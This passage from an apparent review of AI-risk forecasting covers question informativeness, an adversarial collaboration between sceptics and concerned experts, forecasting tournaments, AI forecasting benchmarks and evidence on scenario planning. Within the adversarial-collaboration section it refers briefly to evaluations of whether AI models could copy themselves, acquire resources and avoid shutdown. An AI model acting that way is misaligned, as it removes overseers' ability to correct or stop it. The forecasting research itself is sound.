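In the example, the uncertainty starts at 0.469. Once the answer is known, it will be either H(0.20) = 0.722 or H(0.057) = 0.316, with a weighted average of 0.438. On average, the answer therefore removes (0.469 − 0.438)/0.469, or nearly 7 percent, of the uncertainty.

### What the tree questions achieved

The superforecasters scored none of the real questions as highly as the invented one. The best real question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then think the response had done little to prevent a repeat. It reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by an average of 6.3 percent. The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life came next, at 3.6 percent, but most of that came from one forecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and would have raised their estimate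 of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Most of the others would have changed their estimates much less or not at all.

The team compared the tree questions with popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform. The tree questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative on average. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the superforecasters who scored them had already helped choose them from the list of 75, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Still, the difference is large, and some of the platform questions, such as one about language models playing chess, were almost uninformative about extinction for the superforecasters.

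These scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. The team suggests checking in 2030 whether the forecasters react as they said they would. It also says the method took a lot of work, and recommends shorter interviews and fewer questions for most purposes.

Several events together can change a forecast much more than a single event can. Seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94 percent, which would rise to about 10 times that level if all four events happened and fall to about a third of it if none did. Two of the seven had recently raised their overall estimates roughly fourfold, which the team suggested might be due to recent events or the exercise itself.

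### When sceptics and worried experts looked for the same answer

In 2023 the institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might bring the groups closer. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

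Each group could summarise the other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. Both also expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon things could go wrong.

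The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
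| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR found the abilities, the gap would grow, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. It would shrink only if nothing happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise probability of about 22 percent for the finding, which gives an expected gap of

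0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is 1 point less than the current gap. They report a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5 percent, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converted it back. The size of the reduction also depends on whose probability for the finding one uses. Yael puts it at 31.5 percent. With that weighting, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9 percent, the same as Yael's current forecast, so Yael has no reason to expect the gap to narrow on average. Blake thinks the finding less likely, at 15 percent, and so has reason to expect the gap to narrow to about 20.9 points on average.

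Other questions would probably widen the gap between the groups. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers had halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25 to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For both groups, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

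### What this means for a unit with a similar dispute

A forecasting unit whose staff disagree this much shouldn't count on the next few years to settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a single question could settle it, the two sides would probably disagree less already. A sceptic also can't expect to be persuaded often, because the expected changes in a forecast must cancel out. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 percent can see at most a 0.6 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 20 percent, since 0.006 × 0.20 = 0.0012. Someone at 20 percent can think, without contradiction, that they will probably end up near zero, but that may take decades in which nothing terrible happens.

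Impressive progress in AI may not change forecasts of catastrophe much. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic would have put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12 percent if AI solved new mathematical problems and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The median concerned participant would have been slightly less worried if AI solved them.

People can also agree that something happened but draw opposite conclusions from it. Some of the concerned participants said that a METR finding of dangerous abilities would reassure them, because it would show that the tests worked in time. A unit can at least reveal such differences by asking everyone to write down, before the event, what they would believe after either answer. It should also ask about combinations of events. Rosenberg and colleagues did not, so several answers together might achieve more than their 5 percent.

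Short-term questions can still show whose forecasts are more accurate over a few years. The institute leaves open how much success in forecasting 2030 should increase trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100. But a decision maker may not need the dispute resolved. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that AI would kill 60 percent of humanity, because both were far too high. A unit could therefore first ask which probabilities would change its decision, then look for questions whose answers might move its staff's estimates past those thresholds.

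## How accurate are long-range forecasts, by people and by AI systems?

Few people have written down probabilities for events decades away and then waited to score them. Most evidence about long-range forecasting therefore comes from forecasts of a few months or years, and it isn't clear how well the results apply to longer periods.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century, and tried to change each other's minds. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

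According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

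Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

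The averages are 9.7 and 24.6 percent. The four failures probably shouldn't count as separate, since whatever made language models better at exams also helped with the olympiad. The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they did not underrate new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

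The typical participant also failed to beat two rules that need no judgement, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line. A forecasting unit that pays for expert judgement should therefore check it against a simple extrapolation, which costs almost nothing.

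To learn whose long-range views to trust, the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so a decision maker can't use accuracy so far to choose between the sceptics and the worried experts. With only 38 questions, though, a weak relationship would be hard to detect.

### Forecasts old enough to score

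The best evidence over longer periods comes from politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgements that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated the chance that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time on borders. This suggests that predictability depends on the subject as well as on how far ahead the forecast looks. A state can break up within months, whereas nuclear programmes take years to build and the people who study them know what to look for.

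Even with 25 years of data, the results depended on a few events. Tetlock and colleagues asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone slightly differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

People have also graded the predictions of famous futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who proposed nearcasting, judged the record of three science fiction writers respectable overall. Isaac Asimov did well and Robert Heinlein did badly. By contrast, *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), by the software engineer Dan Luu, found that most of the professional futurists he checked, including Ray Kurzweil, got no more than about one prediction in ten right. The two reviews covered different people and used different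 grading rules, and the choice of rules matters a great deal when a prediction is vague. Hardly any of the predictions came with a probability, so nobody can tell whether the futurists were overconfident or just guessing.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts every month to track how opinion changes. The project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is due to run for three years and also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

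In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the desk work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year, on the same assumption, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 without that assumption, and the chance reaches 50 percent around 2058.

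AI nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts within three weeks of the survey opening. On 20 April, when it opened, the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success, according to METR. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while people were still answering the survey, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

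*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists several forecasts that proved too low. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most panellists forecast lower scores, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

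The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. AI 2027 was also among the closer forecasts, and its authors estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it predicted. But most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, which is easy to forget when reading a list of benchmarks.

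The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the popular forecasts err in the opposite direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI recorded and 41 times what Google recorded. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a benchmark, but Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October.

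Todd and Naam can both be right. Forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise, and anyone who judges usefulness directly from test scores will overestimate what AI does in an office. A unit that advises on cyber attacks may care more about what a model can do at its best, while one that advises on employment may care more about what it does reliably in everyday use.

Extending a trend doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the forecaster has to choose which trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted that the length of tasks AI could complete half the time would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra went higher in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called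 the forecast much too conservative. But the 95 percent interval around the new measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well, which makes it harder to judge how far off the forecasts were.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The larger surveys of AI researchers, which reporters often quote, give less stable forecasts than LEAP. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform people at every task, moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two, so researchers had a good reason to update, but a 13-year change in one year means that anyone who had planned around 2060 was relying on quite a fragile estimate.

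The wording of a survey question alone can move forecasts by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can ask for the chance that something happens by 2040, or for the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. People with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both, so the difference suggests that many respondents form an opinion only when asked.

The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after their date for machines outperforming people at every task. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. Some respondents may have read the question that way, but they were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. If they did as asked, much of the gap is another effect of wording, since a job is made up of tasks.

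Surveys of researchers have sometimes been accurate. In 2016, 352 leading researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with events and found the overall pace "just right". A later survey was much less accurate on mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

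Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is some evidence for the earlier dates, but weaker than it would be if the methods were independent, because researchers, traders and modellers all saw the same new AI models and read each other's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

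### A trend that changed direction

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining loss figures that anyone extending the earlier trend line would have predicted wrongly. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI had tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code.

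Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

People disagree about what caused the break. One explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it fixed the problem, two years of research took effect at once. If so, the fast rate may not last, and a line drawn through the whole period could be a better guide than the recent slope.

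Broader measures of AI's abilities don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesise that the difference arises because some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. A forecaster who followed only the broader measures would have missed nothing so far, but one who followed only the loss would have had to decide, with less than a year of data, whether the overall trend had changed or one company had caught up.

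### How ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and their accuracy is hard to test. Some researchers ask them about past events and try to hide the outcomes, but information about those outcomes often leaks through search results or training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* advises against treating such tests as proof that AI matches the best human forecasters.

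ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids the leak by using only questions about the future. Software generates new questions from nine sources. Five are datasets, including share prices and records of armed conflict, which are used for questions such as whether a figure will be higher on a certain date. The other four are forecasting platforms and prediction markets, whose questions more often concern one-off events. Once the outcomes are known, the institute computes Brier scores and adjusts them for the difficulty of each question, so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

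In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In early 2026 the gap was 0.017. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend to predict that AI would draw level in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. AI drew level in July 2026, four months earlier than predicted but within the interval.

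The Forecasting Research Institute published the July results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, writes smaller questions for itself, searches for news and combines the answers of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. Overall, the test for a difference between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally good forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41 percent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. None of these tests found a statistically significant difference, but that does not show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

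The institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so none of them answered the questions that the newest AI systems did. The comparison relies on the adjustment for difficulty, which the institute warns becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the result. The institute planned a new round with people for autumn 2026.

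Metaculus runs a contest that avoids this problem because ten professional forecasters and the AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
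| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an organisation that buys AI forecasts needs to choose the system carefully.

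*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's open summer contest on 20 August. Robert de Neufville works with one of the companies that build these bots, but only a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

These results are for short-range forecasts and provide very little evidence about how accurate forecasts for 2050 would be. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so a good part of its score may come from questions that resolved within weeks.

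### Questions that AI forecasters find harder

The practical advantage of AI forecasters is their low cost and speed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An AI system can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, including obscure ones that no prediction market would list.

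Decision makers mostly want conditional forecasts, though. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of about a year ago, they were significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The researchers were preparing a new test.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead readers about a policy's effect. Suppose a health ministry proposes a law requiring safety checks in DNA synthesis machines, and the law would halve the risk of an outbreak. Dangerous and quiet years are equally common, but parliament is more likely to pass the law in a dangerous year. Comparing the forecast risk with and without the law would then understate how much the law helps.

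| | Chance the law passes | Outbreak without the law | Outbreak with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Quiet year | 20% | 2% | 1% |

If the law passes, the year has an 80 percent chance of being dangerous, so the probability of an outbreak is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 percent. If it doesn't pass, the chance of a dangerous year is 20 percent, and the probability of an outbreak is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. Both forecasts are right, but a minister who compared them would wrongly conclude that the law causes outbreaks, when it halves the risk in dangerous years and in other years.

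The remedy is to ask separately about dangerous and quiet years. Ten such background factors, each with two values, give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for software. It is hard to check whether AI systems answer such questions well, because nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what difference it makes. A game is much simpler than a country, but researchers can at least use it to test whether an AI system confuses cause with coincidence.

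AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. This is a problem for organisations concerned with existential risk, which would most like help with predicting AI.

### AI systems in foresight research

Giving a probability is a small part of a forecasting unit's work, which also includes finding data, deciding which facts matter and writing up the result. RAND has tried sharing this work with AI. Language models wrote most of the text of Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting from the lead researcher's outlines, and people checked and revised it over dozens of rounds. The team credits the models with covering a large literature quickly, but it had to remove references to papers that didn't exist, misattributed quotations,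 outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than the sources justified. Overstated claims are the most dangerous of these mistakes in a forecasting unit, because readers can look up a reference more easily than they can notice that a "perhaps" has been removed. The team used models from late 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

### From one year to twenty

Crowds of forecasters do well on average over short periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were biased in some high-stakes areas.

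But forecasts can be right on average and still miss the events that matter most. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (2026), Erika Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, graded 135 outlooks for the coming year that banks and political-risk firms had published over a decade. She found that only 16 percent named the event that later moved markets.

Good scores on one-year forecasts are weak evidence of accuracy over twenty years, partly because not much happens in a year. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a forecaster believes the chance is 1 percent. Over one year, the error adds an expected penalty of (0.02 − 0.01)², or 0.0001, to the forecaster's Brier score, which is too small to notice. Over twenty years, the true probability is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent, while the forecaster's estimate would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18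 percent. The expected penalty is then more than 200 times as large.

Errors in growth rates compound. If a quantity grows fivefold each year, a model that assumes threefold growth will be too low by a factor of 1.7 after one year and about 165 after ten. The best-known early model of AI timelines, which Cotra published in 2020, had a similar problem. It used comparisons with the brain and other biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. A later review, described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that the model had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines spending, cheaper chips, longer training runs and better algorithms.

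Short and long forecasts may also require different skills. Following the news closely helps with a question about next month, but less with one about 2046, whose answer may depend on a technology that nobody has thought of yet. Forecasters learn from feedback, which they get hundreds of times a year on short-range questions but only once or twice in a career on twenty-year ones.

A unit can partly check the accuracy of its long-range forecasts. It can score old forecasts, as Tetlock and colleagues did, though it should choose them without looking at the outcomes. It can also ask for forecasts over several time spans and measure how quickly accuracy falls as the span grows. The questions need to be similar for this to work, which is hard to ensure when staff pick their own, as they did at Coefficient Giving. A unit can also check immediately whether a person's forecasts are consistent with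 each other. For example, a 1 percent chance of a disaster every year is inconsistent with a 5 percent chance over twenty years.

The next large group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resolves in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, which would be little evidence that they forecast better.

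## Do scenario and role-play exercises change what people judge and decide?

Researchers cannot give a set of scenarios a Brier score, so the case for using them rests on how they affect the people who read them or act them out. Supporters claim that exercises change people's beliefs, improve decisions, and lead to better results for the organisations that use them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an official can leave a workshop with worse beliefs than before, and a company can make a sensible decision and still lose money.

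Much of the usual evidence is anecdotal. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, senior managers at the parcel company UPS considered four scenarios, and one about a deregulated global market convinced them to invest in retail shops. The scenario may have changed their minds, or they may have already wanted the shops and picked out the scenario that supported buying them. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports finding only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all with students.

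### Do scenarios make people less confident?

Two of the three experiments measured confidence and reached opposite results. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students choose a strategic issue and forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, the students widened their ranges, showing less confidence. Planners usually hope for this, because people tend to make their ranges too narrow. But the experiment had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges only because they were asked to think again.

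Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group, in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the control group or in how well the students knew the subject. The second explanation seems plausible, because a scenario may unsettle someone who already has a view about their own industry, while someone who knows little about the subject may treat it as information.

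### A day of scenarios for freight experts

Phadnis and colleagues tested people closer to real decision makers, in three workshops at American transport agencies that wanted advice on what to build over the next 30 years. Participants included freight company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They then spent a morning on one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random within each professional group, and answered again. After lunch they saw how the groups working on other scenarios had judged the same investments, and answered a last time.

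Participants changed many of their judgements, but their average confidence barely changed. In the first workshop, at a state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements (55 percent) were different at the end of the day. In the second, at a seaport, 198 of 285 (69 percent) were different, while average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Some of these changes are probably noise. There was no control group, and the port's experts chose from seven levels of confidence, so a person could easily pick a neighbouring level the second time without having learned anything.

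The direction of the changes is more informative. Each group voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in its own scenario. Of the changed judgements about investments the group had voted useful, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgements. For investments voted wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Random noise wouldn't produce this pattern, but group discussion could. The experts whose opinions changed also cast the votes, so a persuasive colleague could have influenced both, even if the scenario had little effect.

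If the scenarios did cause the changes, some of those changes may not have been justified. The final question was about the real future, and the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so an expert given a future full of local manufacturing had no more reason to expect it than an expert given a different one. Some experts might reasonably have changed their answers because they noticed a new use for a rail line, but part of the shift may just reflect a morning spent imagining one world. A unit that shows its decision maker a single vivid story, such as AI 2027, risks swaying their judgment in the same way.

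Scenarios had less effect on the people who were surest. At the port, experts who started out certain changed only 37 percent of their judgements after the single scenario, compared with 71 percent for all the experts. Phadnis and colleagues note that the scale partly explains this, since someone who is already certain can't become more so. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that scenarios cure overconfidence, which planners often recommend them for.

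### Evidence that decisions improve

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money and decide later. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 percent before the exercise to 50 percent afterwards, while the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 percent.

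Whether this is an improvement depends on the drawbacks of flexibility. If a port is already overcrowded, waiting to see what happens may be the worse choice, and Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the poor state of American infrastructure may explain why half the recommendations did not change. People who believe the future is deeply uncertain would favour the shift, but nobody has checked whether the flexible plans served the agency better.

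Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tried to measure decision quality more directly, with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. It also improved decision quality more than the usual strategic planning tools did. The first result is more convincing, because choices that depend on the wording are faulty whatever the right answer is. The second result relies on the students' ratings of their own decisions, and people who have just worked through an elaborate method may well feel that they decided carefully.

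A business simulation can test decisions without self-ratings because its rules determine which strategy works. *Overcoming strategic persistence* used a simulation in which players had to abandon a previously successful strategy and find another. Imagining several futures helped them switch, apparently by making them believe in the new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. This is decent evidence that scenarios make people less attached to an old plan. But the designers made switching the correct move, so the experiment can't show whether scenario users would also abandon a plan they should keep.

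### When the probabilities add up to more than 100 percent

Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that scenario exercises can also distort judgment. He asked specialists to imagine in detail how various futures might come about for countries such as Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent, even though only one could happen. The effect was larger among the flexible, self-critical thinkers Tetlock called foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters. They could see how almost any outcome might happen, so they raised its probability.

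Suppose the health ministry from the DNA synthesis example assumes that only four outcomes are possible for 2030. Its staff estimate the probability of each, write a story about how each could happen, and then estimate the probabilities again, considering one story at a time. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Before the stories | After the stories | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large suppliers keep most of the market | 50% | 45% | 32% |
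| Laboratories switch to machines with safety checks | 25% | 40% | 29% |
| Laboratories switch to machines without checks | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| Governments ban the machines | 10% | 25% | 18% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

The probabilities in the middle column can't all be right. Someone who believed them would think 45p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the large suppliers keep the market, and 40p, 30p and 25p fair prices for tickets on the other three outcomes. They would pay £1.40 for four tickets that together pay exactly £1.

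Dividing each figure by 1.4 corrects the total, but the dull outcome has still fallen from 50 to 32 percent even though the staff have learned nothing new about the world. The error is also easy to miss, because a minister who asks only about machines without safety checks will hear 30 percent instead of 15, and nobody will notice that the total is wrong. A unit can guard against this by recording estimates before staff write the stories, asking for all the probabilities together afterwards, and making staff give a reason for each change.

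The inflation may be useful for some people. Someone who gives 97 percent to "nothing much changes" would benefit from taking the alternatives more seriously, even for a poor reason. Schoemaker thought scenarios helped psychologically in roughly this way, by using people's weakness for detailed stories to counteract their overconfidence. But the two errors need not be the same size. The people who most need the correction may also resist it, as the most certain freight experts did, while their open-minded colleagues overcorrect.

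### Do organisations that use foresight get better results?

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) provides the best-known evidence on results. Rohrbeck and Kum surveyed large European companies in 2008 and got usable answers from 83 of the 467 they had invited. Ten questions measured how much foresight each company needed, given how complex and changeable its market was. Another 35 measured how well developed its foresight was, including how it noticed changes, interpreted them and tried out responses. They converted both results to a four-level scale. They called the roughly 36 percent of companies whose levels matched "vigilant", those with more foresight than they needed "neurotic", and those with less "vulnerable" or "in danger".

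Seven years later, the vigilant companies had an average profitability of 16 percent, against an industry average of 12 percent, which Rohrbeck and Kum describe as 33 percent higher. Their market value had grown by an average of 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for the whole sample, which is where the often quoted figure of 200 percent additional growth comes from. Vigilant companies made up 63 percent of those with the best profits in their industries and 24 percent of those with the worst.

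These are large differences between small groups. Rohrbeck and Kum had profit figures for 70 companies and market values for only 42. If 36 percent of the 42 were vigilant, that group had about 15 companies, and one company that grew by 600 percent would add 40 percentage points to its average. They treated any difference above 15 percent as significant instead of using the usual statistical tests.

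The study also can't show that foresight caused the better results. The questionnaire asked whether people share information freely and challenge basic assumptions, which well-run companies probably do whether or not they have a foresight team. Rohrbeck and Kum looked at results in 2008 to try to rule out the possibility that successful companies can afford more foresight. The companies that performed best that year were, on average, less well prepared than those that performed worst.

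That answers one objection but raises another. Companies tend to return to their usual results after an unusually good or bad year. The better prepared companies were the weaker ones in 2008, so they may have improved partly for this reason, especially since 2008 was a year of financial crisis. To separate this from the effect of preparation, a study would have to compare prepared and unprepared companies with similar past results. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend controlling for past performance in a larger sample but did not do so themselves. They still call their evidence strong, which seems too generous. They also studied commercial rivalry over seven years, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about a ministry or foundation that hopes to prevent a catastrophe.

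### How a role-play exercise runs

In a role-play exercise, participants act out a scenario, so each has to deal with people who want something different. Intelligence Rising, a game about AI developed by researchers at Cambridge and other universities, is one of the better documented examples. After more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players each, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) described how it worked in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*.

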